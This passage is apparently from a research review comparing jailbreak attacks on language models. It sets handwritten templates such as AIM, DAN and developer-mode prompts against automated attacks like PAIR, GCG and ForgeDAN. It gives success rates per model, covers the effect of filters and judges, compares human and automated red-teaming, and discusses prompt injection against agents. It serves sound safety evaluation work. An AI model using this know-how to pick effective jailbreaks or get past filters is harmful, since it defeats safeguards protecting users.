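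The templates succeeded 20% of the time on the November snapshot of GPT-3.5, well above the 2.8% in HarmBench. The requests and judges were different, but the choice of templates probably also raised the success rate, since Shen and colleagues found a few that still worked on that snapshot.

A broader comparison gave some templates much higher scores. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), later published as JailbreakRadar, tested 17 attacks on eight models with 160 questions. Three of the attacks, AIM and two "developer mode" prompts, were the templates with the most votes on JailbreakChat. GPT-4 judged the responses. The table gives success rates in percent.

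| Target model | AIM | Developer mode (two versions) | PAIR | Direct request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | 99 | 91, 89 | 76 | 52 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 93 | 79, 65 | 54 | 38 |
| PaLM 2 | 88 | 61, 54 | 78 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99 | 73, 53 | 62 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 8, 51 | 80 | 38 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 14, 20 | 48 | 31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2, 0 | 46 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0, 0 | 41 | 39 |

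AIM beat PAIR on half of the models. Its 99% success rate on GPT-3.5 probably comes from the June 2023 snapshot, and Chen and colleagues also found that AIM almost always worked on that snapshot.

In HarmBench, Llama 2 refused nearly everything, so a template could hardly lower the success rate. Chu and colleagues' Llama results help with this problem because many of their questions are mild enough that the Llama models answer them when asked directly. Putting the same questions into a template cut the success rate on Llama 3 from 39% to almost zero, so the model was evidently reacting to the template as well as to the question.

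Chu and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may have learned to detect unusual features of jailbreak prompts, but they were explaining a different result, that jailbreaks developed on Vicuna did worse on the Llama models than direct requests did. Meta could have trained the models on known templates or on role-play jailbreaks more generally, and the scores fit either explanation. AutoDAN, which uses a program to rework handwritten jailbreaks, still reached 52% on Llama 3 and 50% on Llama 3.1, so whatever the models had learned was much less effective against it.

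### Filters and a new snapshot

Chao and colleagues noticed that many of their ten templates mention AIM or DAN by name, and suggested that a well-designed filter could stop them. Chu and colleagues tested eight defences, including Prompt-Guard, a small model that Meta trained to recognise jailbreaks. Prompt-Guard reduced the success rates of the three handwritten templates, and of most automated attacks that start from a handwritten prompt, to zero or close to it, but PAIR's success rate fell only from 61% to 53%. With all eight defences together, the three templates never succeeded and PAIR still succeeded 17% of the time.

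The templates resemble one another closely enough for a single filter to catch nearly all of them, while PAIR's prompts have less in common.

Chu and colleagues also repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On 16 February 2024, the name "GPT-3.5 Turbo" switched from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024. Every attack except PAIR then became less effective. The handwritten templates lost most of their effect, while TAP and GPTFuzz, an attack that randomly varies handwritten prompts, stayed fairly stable. GPT-4 kept the same snapshot throughout, and the attacks' scores against it hardly changed.

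These tests therefore measured the effect of a new version, with little sign that OpenAI had changed an old one without announcing it. The results match the 2023 evidence that templates stopped working on GPT-3.5 after June, but the tests did not include the November snapshot, so they cannot date the change more precisely.

### When DAN beats GCG

GCG's large lead in HarmBench depends on having the target model's weights. *FORGEDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks in a setting where the attacker sees only the model's responses. It used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, an older benchmark, and counted an attack as successful only if the model complied and produced harmful content. The table gives the results in percent.

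| Target model | DAN prompts | PAIR | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.4 | 35.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.7 | 8.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6 | 40.6 | 2.3 |
| TranSpec-13B | 41.0 | 46.9 | 3.9 |

DAN beat GCG on all four models, beat PAIR on Gemma 2 and tied with PAIR on Qwen2.5. Cheng and colleagues attribute GCG's low scores to the restricted access. But the weights of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 are public, so a real attacker could run GCG on them without that restriction. The low scores are more realistic for a model that people can reach only through a website.

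The comparison did not include direct requests as a control, so it is unclear how much of the 41% success rate on TranSpec-13B, a company's private model, was due to the DAN prompt. Cheng and colleagues were also promoting their own attack, ForgeDAN, and had little reason to make rival attacks perform as well as possible. ForgeDAN starts from a DAN-style template and repeatedly varies it. It succeeded 98.3% of the time on Gemma 2, compared with 23.7% for the unaltered DAN prompts, and 58.7% of the time on DeepSeek-V3, compared with 4.4%. DAN-style templates could therefore still work well on these two models once a program had adapted the text.

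### How the judge affects the ranking

Rankings can also change when a different judge scores the same attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran eight attacks on three small models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and judged the results in three ways. The first method counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences. The third used the language model Qwen3 to rate whether the response was specific and convincing. One of the attacks, DeepInception, is a fixed science-fiction template that researchers wrote. The table shows success rates across all three models.

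| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepInception template | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |

Translation fell from first to last among the eight attacks. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving the attacker anything useful.

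The template's ranking changed just as much. DeepInception never succeeded under the trained classifier, but it beat both PAIR and GCG when Qwen3 was the judge. Qwen3 had also guided PAIR's revisions, which should have favoured PAIR under that judge if it had any effect. Nobody has checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting, so the third column may not be the correct one.

Nguyen and colleagues then changed the number of attempts each attack had on Vicuna. In the main test, DeepInception had one response per request and succeeded 32% of the time. An automated attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When DeepInception had five responses and the rewriting attack had only one search, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack had fewer starting points as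 well as fewer attempts, so the number of responses alone may not explain its lower success rate.

HarmBench's judge should reject a response that only translates the request. Even so, a modest lead for PAIR over the templates is less reliable than the large gaps on Llama 2 and GPT-4.

### People writing new jailbreaks

In the multi-turn study by Li and colleagues, experienced testers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. They worked on 240 HarmBench behaviours and had 30 minutes for each. If the first person failed to get a complete answer, others could start again without seeing the earlier attempt. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the apparent successes.

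On three of the defences, the human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks, including PAIR, GCG and AutoDAN. The gap was this large even though a behaviour counted as an automated success if any of the six attacks worked. On the fourth defence, CYGNET, the testers succeeded 70.4% of the time. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but under different conditions.

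The comparison was uneven because about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, while every automated attack had to work in a single message. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the results one-to-one. The human attacks also took an average of 13 to 17 minutes for each success, depending on the defence.

Stronger automated attacks have since matched human testers against at least one of these defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write jailbreaks by rewarding it for progress. Its jailbreaks succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench behaviours they tried against Circuit Breakers, one of the defences Li and colleagues' testers had attacked.

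Nasr and colleagues also compared people with an automated search, this time on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. More than 500 people entered a contest with cash prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both sides attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries.

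That result compares hundreds of people with a single run of one search program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the other two did worse than the search.

Data from an online puzzle site favour automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Many of the challenges involved getting a model to reveal protected information. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Users chose their own methods, though, and those able to write an attack program may have been more skilled. Users who succeeded by hand were often faster than those who succeeded with automation.

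People and programs also tend to find different weaknesses. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often miss the unnatural strings that programs such as GCG discover. Programs do not easily find some human strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns, and these strategies often work on many models once found.

### Fixed text against newer models

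The prompt-injection tests include a comparison much like HarmBench's, but on models from 2025. Nasr and colleagues tried a fixed template from an existing benchmark, then used their search program to write and revise its own text. With no added defence, the template succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the search 100%. On GPT-5 Mini, the template never succeeded and the search succeeded 75% of the time. The search had far more chances, with up to 800 queries per scenario, but half of its successes on GPT-5 Mini came within 58 queries.

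Adding a filter made little difference. The search succeeded 94% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by PromptGuard. That filter is from the same Meta line that had stopped the jailbreak templates in Chu and colleagues' tests. Nasr and colleagues conclude that near-zero success rates for a fixed set of known attacks give a false sense of security. However, these tests used prompt injection, which is a different problem from jailbreaking, and the fixed template was not a DAN prompt.

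*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an automated attack got 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts past the classifier protecting three recent Claude models. Most of the other jailbreaks tested, including role-play, rarely got past it.

Known jailbreaks can still work on open models if the attacker chooses well among them. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, collected 70 jailbreaks and tested them on 15 open models. A program tried jailbreaks on practice requests and learned which ones worked best on each model. Its average success rate on new requests was as high as 97%. The best jailbreak varied between models and was often not obvious.

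The collection covers many kinds of jailbreak, so its overall success rate doesn't measure how well DAN would do alone. Cheng and colleagues scored DAN separately, but the three public models in their test all date from 2024. Even among those models, DAN's success rate ranged from 4% to 41%.
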